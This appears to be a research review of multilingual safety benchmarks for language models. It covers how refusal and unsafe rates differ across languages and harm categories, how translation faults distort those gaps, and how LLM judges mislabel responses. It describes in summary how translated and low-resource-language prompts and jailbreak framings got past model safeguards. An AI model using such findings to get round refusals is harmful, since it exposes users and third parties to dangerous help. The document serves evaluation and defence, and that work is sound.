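Harmful help accounts for very little of these refusal gaps. On average, the models refused 94.8% of the English prompts and 24.3% of the Somali ones. They gave harmful help on 5.3% of prompts in English and 7.5% in Somali. The other 68.3% of Somali responses were invalid, compared with none in English. Invalid responses therefore account for about 68 points of the 70.5-point drop in refusals, and harmful help for about 2. Aya-23-8B helped with fewer harmful requests in Somali (4%) than in English (17%).

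The ranking by hazard therefore probably reflects where the models handled Somali poorly more than which harms they would help with. A control test with 50 harmless Somali prompts supports this interpretation: Gemma-2-9B stayed on topic for 62% of them, and the other three models for 22% or less.

Misinformation may have the narrowest gap because the models refused such requests less often in English, which would leave less room for the refusal rate to fall in other languages. The published category figures include only the gaps, so they can't confirm this.

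### Adversarial and contextual prompts in Indic languages

In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of prompt rather than a list of hazards. Their test set, CompositeHarm, takes 140 prompts from AttaQ, which they describe as adversarial because it disguises requests through role play or indirect wording. Another 140 come from MM-SafetyBench, which places harms in realistic contexts. A model translated all 280 into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Gujarati and Kannada, and student reviewers fluent in each language corrected the translations. An LLM then judged whether the tested model had refused each prompt and whether its response was harmful. The table gives the averages for three open models (GPT-OSS 20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B).

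| | Refusal rate | Unsafe rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Shukla and colleagues report that rates of unsafe responses rose sharply in the Indic languages for adversarial prompts and less steeply for contextual ones. Llama-3-8B had the highest rates, above 45% in Gujarati and Kannada. They conclude that safety training depends heavily on English sentence structure, which translation disrupts more than it disrupts the meaning of a harmful request.

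The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The paper contrasts the two kinds of prompt without giving rates for each. It also notes that the MM-SafetyBench prompts mostly led to hallucinated or misaligned responses and contributed little to either rate. Unsafe rates for contextual prompts may therefore have risen slowly because the models seldom engaged with the request in any language. MM-SafetyBench was made for models that take images as well as text, and some of its questions may make little sense without the picture.

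The paper also describes the unclassified remainder as much smaller in English than in the Indic languages, but its own figures give 56.0% for both English and Gujarati. The 280 prompts cover violence, discrimination, fraud, misinformation and other subjects, but the paper does not break down its results by hazard. It instead compares ways of asking, as XSafety does with its attack categories.

### Current models

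The wide gaps so far come from small or older models. Lee and colleagues reran MultiJail on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, collecting 81,900 responses in its ten languages. They compared two groups of languages: the three low-resource ones, and English together with the three high-resource ones. The two groups differed by at most 1 percentage point for every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

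Results for other models vary more. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 for safety in English and 0.53 over all four languages, so the other three must average about 0.49, which is 0.16 below English. The same calculation gives a gap of 0.11 for Llama 3 8B and −0.04 for DeepSeek V3.2, which was slightly safer outside English. Gaikwad found unsafe rates between 6.7% and 10.7% for Llama-3.1-8B in five languages, compared with zero in English.

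A small average gap between languages can hide a large one for a single type of harm. MultiJail has 315 prompts, so a gap of one percentage point is about three prompts. If all three had the same harm tag, and that tag covered 18 prompts, the gap for that tag would be about 17 points.

AI laboratories could look for such gaps with their own, much larger test sets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). Across all areas and languages combined, the underlying model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of these requests, and to 99.53% when it had the instructions used on the company's consumer site.

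According to the card, the new model did almost 2 points worse than Claude Opus 5 without those instructions, mostly because of its responses about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. In one case, the model refused to give a drug dose but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict and flags such responses even when they discourage drug use. The card doesn't report whether such responses were more common in Hindi than in English.

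That omission matters because a low overall unsafe rate can hide a high rate for one area in one language. The 16 areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. If each had the same number of prompts, an overall rate of 0.47% could come from one combination with a rate of about 53% and no unsafe responses in the other 111. Nothing suggests that this happened.

According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's results differed only minimally between the seven languages, but it failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal substances. This suggests that type of harm had a large effect overall and language a small one, but it doesn't show whether the gap between languages varied by type of harm. Anthropic also built a harder test set for Claude Opus 4.6, with 5,000 harmful prompts in each of 14 policy areas. That would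 be enough to measure such variation precisely, but Anthropic ran the set only in English.

### How the rankings compare

The next table lists the hazards with the largest and smallest gaps in the 2023 studies and the later ones. The studies use different measures, so the order of hazards can be compared between rows only with caution, and the sizes of the gaps can't be compared at all.

| Test set | Measure | Widest gap or highest rate | Narrowest or reversed gap |
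|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety, 2023 | Unsafe rate, ChatGPT | Commonsense physical safety, then goal hijacking | Not singled out |
| MultiJail, 2023 | Unsafe rate, ChatGPT | Weapons in Bengali; substance abuse in Thai | Not singled out |
| AdvBench, 2023 | Combined score over four low-resource languages, GPT-4 | Terrorism, financial manipulation, misinformation | Not singled out |
| M-ALERT | Gap in unsafe rate, one model and language at a time | Thinness in French (46 points); tax crime in Italian (32 points) | Propaganda in Spanish (−44 points, Mistral Small) |
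| CompositeHarm | Rise in unsafe rate, three models | Adversarial prompts | Contextual prompts |
| SomaliBench | Gap in refusal rate, average of four models | Privacy (80 points) | Misinformation (53 points) |

No hazard ranks first in more than one row. The results conflict most clearly on misinformation. It was one of the three topics with the highest unsafe rates in low-resource languages in the AdvBench study, but it has the narrowest gap in SomaliBench. In M-ALERT, the gap is reversed for propaganda, the category closest to misinformation.

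Part of this conflict comes from comparing a rate with a gap. A hazard that models handle badly even in English can have a high unsafe rate in every language and a narrow gap, as propaganda does in M-ALERT. But this doesn't reconcile the AdvBench result with the others, because misinformation had both a high rate and a wide gap in that study. GPT-4 gave five unsafe answers to the 520 English prompts. Even if all five were about misinformation, the English rate for a topic of average size would be about 15%, far below the combined score for the low-resource languages, which averaged 79% over all topics.

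### Why they disagree

The choice of measure can change the result even within a single study. In CompositeHarm, the models refused slightly more often in Marathi than in English but also gave unsafe responses more than twice as often. Marathi therefore looks marginally safer than English when judged only by refusals, but clearly less safe when judged only by unsafe responses. SomaliBench ranks hazards by refusals, while the other sets in the table use unsafe responses, so its order might well change if it used unsafe responses too.

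A single category label can also cover prompts with very different gaps. M-ALERT splits self-harm into three categories, and for Aya-23-8B the gaps between English and French are 46 points for thinness, 38 for other self-harm and 2 for suicide. Two test sets that each had a single self-harm category could report very different gaps for this model if they combined the three in different proportions. The same problem applies to misinformation, which includes misleading reviews in the AdvBench study, while SomaliBench's definition mentions propaganda and manipulative political narratives.

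Results also depend on which languages a benchmark includes. On tax crime, Llama-3-8B's gap with English was 1 point in French and 32 in Italian, so a version of M-ALERT without Italian would have found little difference. Rankings of harm types by unsafe rate may be more stable. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, found that physical harm, malware and illegal activity had the three highest unsafe rates in almost all its languages. This is evidence that the type of harm affects unsafe rates across languages, but the gaps between languages could still be any size that leaves the order unchanged.

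For SomaliBench, chance alone could account for much of the ranking. Suppose a category has 15 prompts and the model refuses all of them in English. The refusal gap is then the share of Somali prompts it fails to refuse. If that share is 0.75, its standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. A 95% interval would run from about 53 to 97 points, which covers every category average from misinformation to privacy.

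Averaging over four models reduces the error, but perhaps not by much, because all four answered the same prompts. The standard error halves to about 5.6 points if the models' failures are unrelated, but stays at 11 if they all fail on the same prompts. Seven categories with identical true gaps would typically show a spread of about 2.7 standard errors between the highest and the lowest, or 15 to 30 points. The observed spread is 27 points. The six categories other than misinformation are within 10 points of each other, which is less than chance would usually produce even with the smaller standard error. Misinformation may really have a narrower gap in these models, but the differences among the other six are too small to rank them.

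Chance has much less effect on the large gaps in M-ALERT, which also tests every model with the same prompts, translations and grader. The gap between English and Italian on privacy, the category with the widest gap in SomaliBench, depended heavily on the model. Seven of the ten models had nearly the same unsafe rate in both languages. Of the other three, all from Cohere, Aya Expanse and Command R were each about 16 points less safe in Italian, and Aya-23-8B was 19 points less safe in English.

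## Whether a translated prompt still tests the same hazard

Every language gap reported so far rests on the assumption that a translated prompt tests the same hazard as the original. Psychologists faced this problem decades ago, when they began giving the same intelligence tests and personality questionnaires in several countries. Their rule is that whoever translates a test must show that it still measures the same thing.

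### Construct, method and item bias

*Translating Tests* (van de Vijver and Hambleton, 1996) describes three kinds of bias that can make a translated test misleading. One is construct bias, which occurs when the quality being tested differs between cultures. For example, Western intelligence tests concentrate on reasoning and acquired knowledge, but everyday ideas of intelligence are often broader and can include communication skills and even obedience. A safety test would have construct bias if "insult" covered different acts in English and Japanese, and rewording individual prompts would not fix it.

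Method bias comes from how researchers give a test. People who have never seen a multiple-choice question may do badly whatever the subject. For a language model, this bias comes from whatever surrounds the prompt. Deng and colleagues attached an English jailbreak instruction to the MultiJail prompts. When they translated that instruction, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, although the harmful requests were the same.

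Item bias, also called differential item functioning, affects a single question. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) gives the example of a questionnaire item about checking one's car before a long trip, which does not apply to most students in developing countries. A safety prompt has item bias if a model that is equally safe in two languages is more likely to answer it harmfully in one of them.

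He and van de Vijver note that method bias tends to shift all the scores in a language together. If translation made every Bengali prompt look milder by the same amount, the language gap would be wrong, but the difference between weapons and fraud in Bengali could still be compared with the same difference in English, at least on a scale where the shift is equal. Item bias does not cancel out this way. If faulty prompts are more common under one hazard than another, they can produce a language-by-hazard interaction even when the model treats both hazards alike.

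Statistics alone cannot show whether a refusal gap comes from a faulty prompt or a faulty model. Researchers can check a translated questionnaire by giving both versions to bilingual people. Because the same people answer both, researchers usually attribute any difference to the translation. A model that takes a safety test in English and Bengali also answers both versions, yet researchers usually attribute the difference to the model. Either explanation could be right, so someone who knows both languages has to read the prompts.

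In its first guidelines, the International Test Commission, whose committee began work on the subject in 1993, asks for both expert judgement of each translation and statistical checks of each question. It also tells researchers to document every change and not to take score differences at face value. Van de Vijver and Hambleton explain these guidelines one by one. The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) reorganize the advice into 18 guidelines with a checklist.

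Safety benchmarks more often report a pass rate on a sample of translations, which shows how many prompts are faulty but not which hazards they belong to. Even if MultiJail had met its 97% target exactly, each language could have had nine faulty prompts out of 315. A few of those under one small tag would be enough to distort that tag's unsafe rate.

### Checks that can miss a lost intent

Back-translation is the traditional check. One translator translates the test into the new language, another translates it back, and the researcher compares the result with the original. Much of the method's appeal is that the researcher doesn't need to know the new language.

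Van de Vijver and Hambleton describe an English test question about where a bird with webbed feet would live. The Swedish version used "swimming feet", which gives away the answer. Back-translation could miss this error, because a second translator could easily turn the phrase back into "webbed feet". It also favours literal wording, even when that sounds stilted. In their guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) recommend team translation instead and say that back-translation no longer fits the research.

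Back-translating a harmful prompt would probably reveal that a request to steal a car had become a request to warm one up. The check is less reliable when one language uses a single word for meanings that the other separates. In MultiJail's Bengali version of a prompt about selling drugs to children, the word for drugs means medicine. Because English uses "drugs" for both medicines and illegal drugs, translating the prompt back could restore the original sentence exactly.

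Automated similarity scores have a different weakness. One of them, LaBSE, turns the original sentence and its translation into lists of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Because the score reflects the whole sentence, it may stay high if the translation keeps the car and the alarm but loses the theft.

Zhang and colleagues compared LaBSE and three other automated measures with native speakers' ratings of the MultiJail translations. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.29 for Bengali, 0.24 for Thai and 0.09 for Chinese. They take the Bengali figure as a sign that the measures may be no less reliable for low-resource languages. That is a fair reading, but agreement was weak in all three languages, perhaps partly because the raters considered most of the translations good and so saw few differences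 to rank.

A more direct approach is to check intent separately from meaning. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines how language affects models' use of tools on harmful requests. It used two OpenAI models to judge whether translations into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili kept the requested action, its target and its level of detail. A Google model, the only judge for Lao and Haitian Creole, assessed meaning and harmful intent, and counted partial preservation as failure. It found the intent intact in 93.6% to 100% of translations, depending on the language. At the lowest rate, about 19 of the 296 requests failed the intent check. The Google model's judgments are more independent because OpenAI models also produced the translations.

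Instructions to translators can prevent some of these losses. *IndicSafe* told its translators not to remove or soften harmful intent, and to flag phrases they could not translate. It also told them to use a formal or neutral register unless the context called for another, which could change a prompt written in slang. The rating scale in the MultiJail audit takes off points for such changes.

### What native speakers found in MultiJail

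For that audit, Zhang and colleagues recruited one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Each compared all 315 prompts in their language with the English originals, for 945 pairs in total. They scored the translations from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent), ignoring how harmful the content was. A grammatical translation that lost the harmful intent still counted as a loss of meaning.

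Forty pairs scored 1 or 2 (unintelligible or poor), and another 66 had notable faults. Together they make up 11% of the pairs. Raters had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, and each language had only one rater, so a different rater might have found fewer faults. But 11% is well above what one would expect from a set whose makers aimed for a pass rate of over 97%.

To see whether the faults affected the results, the team used a statistical model. It estimated how much harder each prompt was for models to handle safely in a given language than would be expected from the prompt's difficulty in English and the language's overall effect. This prompt-specific gap averaged 0.58 for translations that scored 1 or 2 and 0.13 for those that scored 4 or 5. Six of the 50 widest gaps were for poor translations, compared with about two expected by chance.

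| Subject in English | Language | Subject after translation | Safe responses | Prompt-specific gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a car in order to steal it | Bengali | Warming a car | 43% | 8.2 |
| Selling illegal drugs to children | Bengali | Selling medicine to children | 70% | 5.2 |
| Starting a car in order to steal it | Chinese | The same, but less plainly criminal | 88% | 2.4 |
| Drugging someone's drink | Chinese | Secretly taking someone's drink | 91% | 1.8 |
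| Drugging someone's drink | Bengali | Drinking someone's drink | 94% | 1.7 |
| Attacking a country with nuclear weapons | Bengali | Letting a country build nuclear weapons | 69% | 1.3 |

The question about warming a car may have drawn so many unsafe ratings partly because of how responses were graded. Both scores that count as safe describe a refusal, so a helpful answer to a harmless question has no obvious place on the scale.

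The translation error does not fully explain the result for the car prompt either. The gap was almost as wide in Thai (7.9), and the Thai version must have scored at least 3, since it is not among the six. The English slang for this kind of theft may make the crime obvious and so prompt the models to refuse. The other languages may lack such a word, so that even a decent translation reads more like a question about starting a car.

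This one prompt is also a large part of why theft appears to have unusually wide gaps between languages. Zhang and colleagues took the 100 widest prompt-specific gaps across all nine languages and averaged them by harm tag. Theft came first, with an average of 4.0 over 18 entries, at least eight of which are versions of the car prompt. Without those eight, theft's average falls to about 2.1, which would put it in the bottom four of the 17 tags. Child abuse came second with two entries, one of which is the Bengali prompt about medicine. The top two rankings therefore depend heavily on two prompts with known translation faults.

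Over the whole test set, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt-specific gaps. This is compatible with the errors in the table because only 4% of the rated pairs were poor translations, and even large effects in those pairs add little to the total variation. The 1% also comes from squaring a rank correlation of about −0.10, which uses the order of the gaps and not their size. The car prompt has a wider gap than other Bengali prompts, but how much wider doesn't affect the result.

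The native speakers' ratings correlated even less with the gaps (−0.01), so awkward translation seems to matter very little on average. The evidence is less clear on whether losing the prompt's criminal intent matters, because the scale does not measure that separately. A translation can score 3 if it is awkward but keeps the intent, or if it is fluent but weakens it.

Poor translation can also make a model look safer. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), unsafe rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu were probably low because bad translations had disrupted the requests. Errors in opposite directions can offset each other when results are averaged over prompts, which is another reason a small average effect doesn't rule out a large effect for a particular hazard.

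### Accurate translations that may not carry over

Some prompts with wide gaps had no translation fault. The native speakers rechecked 30 pairs that had a perfect score but were among the 50 widest gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One Bengali prompt asks for an American politician's Social Security number, an identifier with no exact counterpart in some countries. Another is about escaping the FBI to a country that would not extradite the user to the United States. A Thai prompt asks for the home address of a partner at an American firm, a request the rater thought would not readily seem dangerous in Thai.

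In five of the 12, the rater thought the framing had shifted, so that the prompt seemed less threatening, less specific, or different in formality. These shifts would not show up as translation errors, because the words are right.

A mismatch can also arise when a prompt's subject concerns speakers of the target language more directly than it concerns most English speakers. One of the listed examples is a Bengali prompt that insults people in India, where many Bengali speakers live. It is unclear whether this should make a model more or less likely to refuse. The rater noted only that readers would take the insult differently depending on their ethnicity.

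It is still unclear whether such mismatches cause wide gaps, because the raters looked for them only in prompts with extreme gaps. MultiJail's prompts were written in English and often mention American people and institutions, so mismatches might be about as common in prompts with ordinary gaps. Coding a random sample of those prompts would settle this with little work. Zhang and colleagues call cultural mismatch a plausible but unconfirmed factor. Poor translation and cultural mismatch together could explain 18 of the 50 widest gaps, but not the other 32.

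### Which hazards depend most on wording

The six poor translations in the table come from four English prompts. In three of these prompts, the harm depends on a slang term, and in the fourth it depends on the double meaning of "drugs". Van de Vijver and Hambleton pass on a long-standing recommendation for questionnaires, which is to avoid metaphors and colloquialisms in any text that will be translated. A safety benchmark that followed this rule would translate better, but it would lose the phrases that many people use when they ask about drugs or theft.

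Translation faults are therefore probably more common in hazards with a large slang vocabulary, such as drug dealing, theft and sexual assault. Hate speech has a similar problem, because a slur may have no equally offensive equivalent, and a translator who describes the group in neutral words removes the offence. Requests about fraud, privacy and evading the law often mention a particular agency, document or legal procedure. Even if the translator renders those names accurately, the reader may live under different institutions.

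By contrast, a request that describes physical harm in everyday words should be more likely to test the same hazard after translation. The harm in a sentence about setting fire to a building doesn't depend on any single word, and arson is dangerous in any country.

So far this is only an expectation. Zhang and colleagues do not break down their translation ratings by hazard, so their paper does not show whether drug prompts are translated worse than violence prompts. Four English prompts can show how slang fails in translation, but they are too few to compare hazards.

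The gaps give the idea mixed support. If culture-bound wording were the main cause, hate speech and discrimination should have some of the widest prompt-specific gaps. Among the 100 widest, hate speech averages 2.3 and discrimination 2.2, both lower than the 2.7 for weapons. (These averages include only extreme cases, so they are weak evidence about a typical prompt under any tag.) Some plainly worded prompts also have very wide gaps. One of the widest in Chinese, at 4.5, is for a question about poisonous household goods, and the Chinese rater did not mark that translation as poor. The models may really have handled that request worse in Chinese.

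### How XSafety adapted its prompts

Deng and colleagues told MultiJail's translators to preserve the original meaning, so they kept the FBI in the Bengali version. *All Languages Matter* describes how the XSafety team instead removed prompts tied to China, including a question about how to improve the "quality" of migrants in the Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou area in order to reduce crime.

The team also asked its proofreaders to change any sentence that did not represent harm as people in the target culture would see it. They changed 15.5% of the text in the first round and 3.4% in the second. In a final check of a random 10% of the data, more than 99% passed.

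These changes probably make the prompts more relevant to the people who speak each language. XSafety's example of unfairness is a stereotype about Asians and sport. In French it disparages people from another continent, but in Japanese it is about the reader's own group. A translator could reasonably keep the group, which preserves the wording, or choose another one, which preserves the prejudice against outsiders.

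Because translators adapted some prompts culturally, XSafety is no longer a strictly parallel test set. If the 15.5% applies to prompts, the first round changed about 3,900 of the 25,200 translations. The paper does not report how many of these changes were cultural adaptations and how many were ordinary corrections, or how the changes were divided among the 14 categories. If translators rewrote more insults than crimes, the rewriting could affect the language gap for insults more than the gap for crimes. A similarity score couldn't identify the adapted prompts either, because deliberate adaptations and mistakes would both lower it.

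He and van de Vijver describe this as a general conflict, since making a test as valid as possible in each place can be incompatible with making it comparable between places. The International Test Commission's first guidelines would allow researchers to use adapted questions to study each population separately, but not to compare populations. By that standard, XSafety's adapted prompts can help show how safe ChatGPT is in Hindi, but they should not count toward the gap between Hindi and English.

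Removing the prompts about China instead narrows the category to the kinds of prejudice that the team considered common to all ten languages. Test developers often remove references to particular places and currencies so that a questionnaire will work in several countries, but He and van de Vijver add the condition that these details must not be part of what the test measures. A currency is incidental to most personality tests, but hostility toward migrants from other provinces is part of what unfairness means in China.

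This filtering probably affects some hazards much more than others, because prejudice, insults and illegal activity depend more on local groups and laws than advice on self-injury does. If models are worst at recognizing local forms of prejudice, the filter would remove the prompts that reveal this weakness, and the language gap for unfairness would look narrower than it is. *TukaBench* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this, since its culturally grounded prompts exposed more failures in African languages than direct translations did.

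The filter also targeted only Chinese references. The team considered its English source for commonsense physical safety culturally neutral. But the paper's example from this category is a question about keeping warm whose dangerous option is antifreeze, which has little use in most Bengali-speaking places. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was highest in this category. A check for Chinese references would not have found such unfamiliar objects, and whether they contributed to that rate is unknown.

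## What graders and refusal counts get wrong across languages

Even when a request is translated perfectly, a person or a program still has to label the response. Labeling errors can make the gap between languages appear to vary by type of harm even if the model treated every type alike. These errors matter most for well-defended models, which give so few harmful responses that a few harmless ones wrongly flagged as harmful can outnumber them.

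### XSafety's responses, graded twice

*All Languages Matter*, the XSafety paper, reports a human check of some of ChatGPT's labels. Two people separately labelled 50 responses from each of five categories (crime, insult, unfairness, role play and goal hijacking), in eight languages and from two models, then agreed on a verdict for each response. These are the unsafe rates for ChatGPT's own responses.

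| | Automatic grader | People | Gap with English, automatic | Gap with English, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% | 2.3% | | |
| Chinese | 7.0% | 5.8% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| French | 10.0% | 6.6% | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| German | 9.6% | 9.0% | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Hindi | 13.6% | 9.3% | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| Japanese | 12.0% | 10.6% | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Russian | 12.6% | 8.7% | 10.6 | 6.4 |
| Spanish | 8.0% | 9.5% | 6.0 | 7.2 |

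English is safest in both columns, so the language gap is real. But with human labels the gap is smaller in six of the seven other languages, by about 40% in Hindi, and larger in Spanish. The grader rated Hindi least safe, while people rated Japanese least safe, then Spanish. The change in any one language could be due to chance. With 250 responses per language, the 4.6-point drop in the Hindi gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points.

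*All Languages Matter* also reports that the grader agreed with people on 86.2% of the Hindi responses. That sounds high, but the three Hindi figures together allow us to work out both kinds of error. The grader disagreed with people on 13.8% of responses and flagged 4.3 points more than they did, so it must have wrongly flagged about 9.1% of all responses and missed about 4.8%. It therefore caught only about half of the harmful responses, and about two thirds of those it flagged were harmless. (The English figures don't allow the same calculation, because the published agreement is slightly lower than the two unsafe rates permit.)

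How accurately the grader measured the Hindi gap depended on the model. For Llama 2, the other model in the check, the gap was 23.7 points with automatic labels and 24.7 with human ones. The grader wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless Hindi responses from each model. But Llama 2 gave many more harmful ones, and the grader caught 78% of them, so the harmful responses it missed roughly cancelled out the harmless ones it flagged.

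Errors like these can make the language gap appear to vary by hazard when it doesn't, even if the error rates depend only on the language. Suppose hazard A has a true unsafe rate of 5% in both English and Hindi, and hazard B has 25% in both, so there is no language gap. In English, the grader catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In Hindi, it catches 50% and wrongly flags 10%, roughly as XSafety's grader did.

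| | True rate, both languages | Observed, English | Observed, Hindi | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 5% | 6.4% | 12.0% | +5.6 |
| Hazard B | 25% | 24.0% | 20.0% | −4.0 |

The grader's errors create an interaction of 9.6 points and a gap that changes direction, even though the model behaves identically in both languages. The direction changes because the errors are mostly false flags where harm is rare and mostly misses where it is common. If the grader's error also varies by hazard, as it might when one category is full of veiled insults and another of plain requests for instructions, the distortion can take almost any form.

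XSafety's check doesn't show whether the grader's error varied by hazard, because it doesn't report results by category. Even if it did, in Hindi the 50 responses per category would contain only about five harmful ones, too few to estimate how many the grader catches. The annotators needed to be proficient only in English, so they presumably read translations. If a translation softened a threat, both they and the grader would have missed it.

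The choice of grader can matter more than the language. As graders, Claude 3 flagged 85.1% of ChatGPT's responses and Gemini flagged 44.8%, while people flagged 7.7%.

### The same response in six languages

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the judge in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* by changing only the language of each response. They had GPT-4o mini answer 300 requests about regulated advice (such as finance) or automated decisions, and 56 about violence and other overt harms. They then translated each request and response from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and asked six LLM judges whether the response was safe.

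The table shows how often each judge's verdicts matched across the six languages. Krippendorff's alpha adjusts that figure for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Advice, match | Advice, alpha | Overt harm, match | Overt harm, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.46 | 95% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | undefined | 85% | 0.50 |
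| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.76 |
| Command A | 99% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 0.51 | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% | 0.29 | 95% | 0.75 |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that judges are more reliable on overt harm than on advice. Alpha supports this for every judge with figures for both. But the plain match rate matters more for comparing unsafe rates, and by that measure only Gemini and Claude Haiku were clearly less consistent on advice. The other judges gave nearly every advice response the same verdict, which leaves little variation for alpha to measure. A low match rate also doesn't necessarily distort an unsafe rate, since verdicts that flip equally often in both directions cancel out. The study measures consistency, so it can't show which verdict was right, and some flips may be reasonable reactions to a poor translation.

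The judges also differed on what counts as a hazard. In English, Claude Haiku rated most of the regulated-advice responses unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all. Most other judges rated them safe. A benchmark graded by Claude Haiku would therefore rank regulated advice among the worst hazards, while one graded by GPT-4o mini would find few unsafe responses in that category.

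Insults and prejudice are probably harder still to grade, because their meaning depends on who is speaking and about whom. RTP-LX is a toxicity test set of about 1,000 prompts, some professionally translated from English and others written to elicit abuse specific to one culture. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used it in 17 languages, chosen because Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, supports them. But a scorer that supports a language may still detect translated abuse better than local abuse. If so, the unsafe rate for hate speech would be too low in the languages whose local abuse the scorer detects least well, while the rate for weapons might be about right.

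Few studies report enough to check for this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, lists several that pool agreement figures across languages or don't compare the grader's verdicts with human ones. One Arabic evaluation used a reliability figure for GPT-4 that came from English. Where studies do report agreement by language, the results are sometimes reassuring. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale exactly matched a native speaker's for 85% of English responses, 81% of Chinese and 78% of Hindi. Agreement was about the same in all three languages (0.72, 0.75 and 0.73) on a measure that adjusts for chance and gives credit for near misses. Native speakers didn't check the study's other four languages, and the study doesn't report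 agreement by hazard.

### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

In the joint government test that Vij and colleagues describe, AI safety institutes and other public bodies compared machine and human labels across languages and kinds of harm. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which appear in the results only as models A and B. The full test had 699 prompts in each language: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some languages, including Cantonese and Farsi, had only some of these prompts. An LLM judge labelled each response as acceptable or not, and as a refusal or not. Annotators who knew the language then did the same, and the published rates use the annotators' labels wherever the two differed.

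On average, 85.1% of model A's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of model B's. Every language was within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. Both models did worst on jailbreaking, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, the share of acceptable jailbreaking responses fell to about 50% for at least one model. Both models did best on intellectual property in most languages.

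On privacy, by contrast, English responses were acceptable less often than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for model A and 14 points for model B. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference, but French alone also shows a split between privacy and jailbreaking. Its average gap with English was only about 1 point, yet both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. The privacy difference amounts to only two or three of that set's 36 prompts per model, while the jailbreaking difference amounts to 20 or more.

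The Korean results on jailbreaking are also hard to attribute to chance. In 127 cases, the Korean and English responses genuinely differed in a way that changed the outcome. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in 29. But jailbreaking, like goal hijacking in XSafety, is a form of attack rather than a type of harm, and many of these prompts only try to make the model reveal a password. The results are therefore good evidence that the language gap depends on how a request is made, but weaker evidence that it depends on the harm requested.

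The privacy result could come partly from the annotators. Each institute labelled its own languages, so a stricter English team would make the models look less safe in English. One privacy prompt asked for a student's exam results. In English, a model responded by asking for more details about the student, and the annotator marked this unacceptable because only an outright refusal was acceptable. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in content, but they don't report a separate figure for privacy.

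Irrelevant answers may also contribute. Some privacy prompts name private individuals in Japan, and a model answering in Telugu described one of them as a film star. The Telugu annotator noted that many responses counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the prompt. Irrelevant answers can't explain the French result, since both models wrote good French.

### Where the judge and the annotators disagreed

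The judge and the annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay they disagreed on 5% or less. Privacy caused the most disagreements in English, and jailbreaking caused the most in every other language in which it was tested. Because the judge's error varied by both language and type of harm, it could make refusal gaps between languages seem to depend on the type of harm when they don't.

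The judge's most common error was accepting a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. On jailbreaking, it also had trouble with wording because it had to check whether a response met a specific condition, such as revealing a password or using a particular term. A translated response could convey the term's meaning without using the term, and the judge would miss it.

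The Japanese team published full counts for the 400 prompts on the other four kinds of harm.

| | Model 1, judge | Model 1, people | Model 2, judge | Model 2, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 16.8% | 38.0% | 37.5% | 56.0% |
| Unacceptable | 10.3% | 20.3% | 2.8% | 7.5% |

The judge missed half of model 1's unacceptable responses and nearly two thirds of model 2's. A study that relied on it would have made Japanese look 5 to 10 points safer than people found it, whereas XSafety's grader made Hindi look less safe. Because these errors run in opposite directions, there is no standard correction for judge error outside English. The human labels are also imperfect, because the annotators could see the judge's verdict. They agreed with all 52 of its "unacceptable" labels, perhaps partly out of deference.

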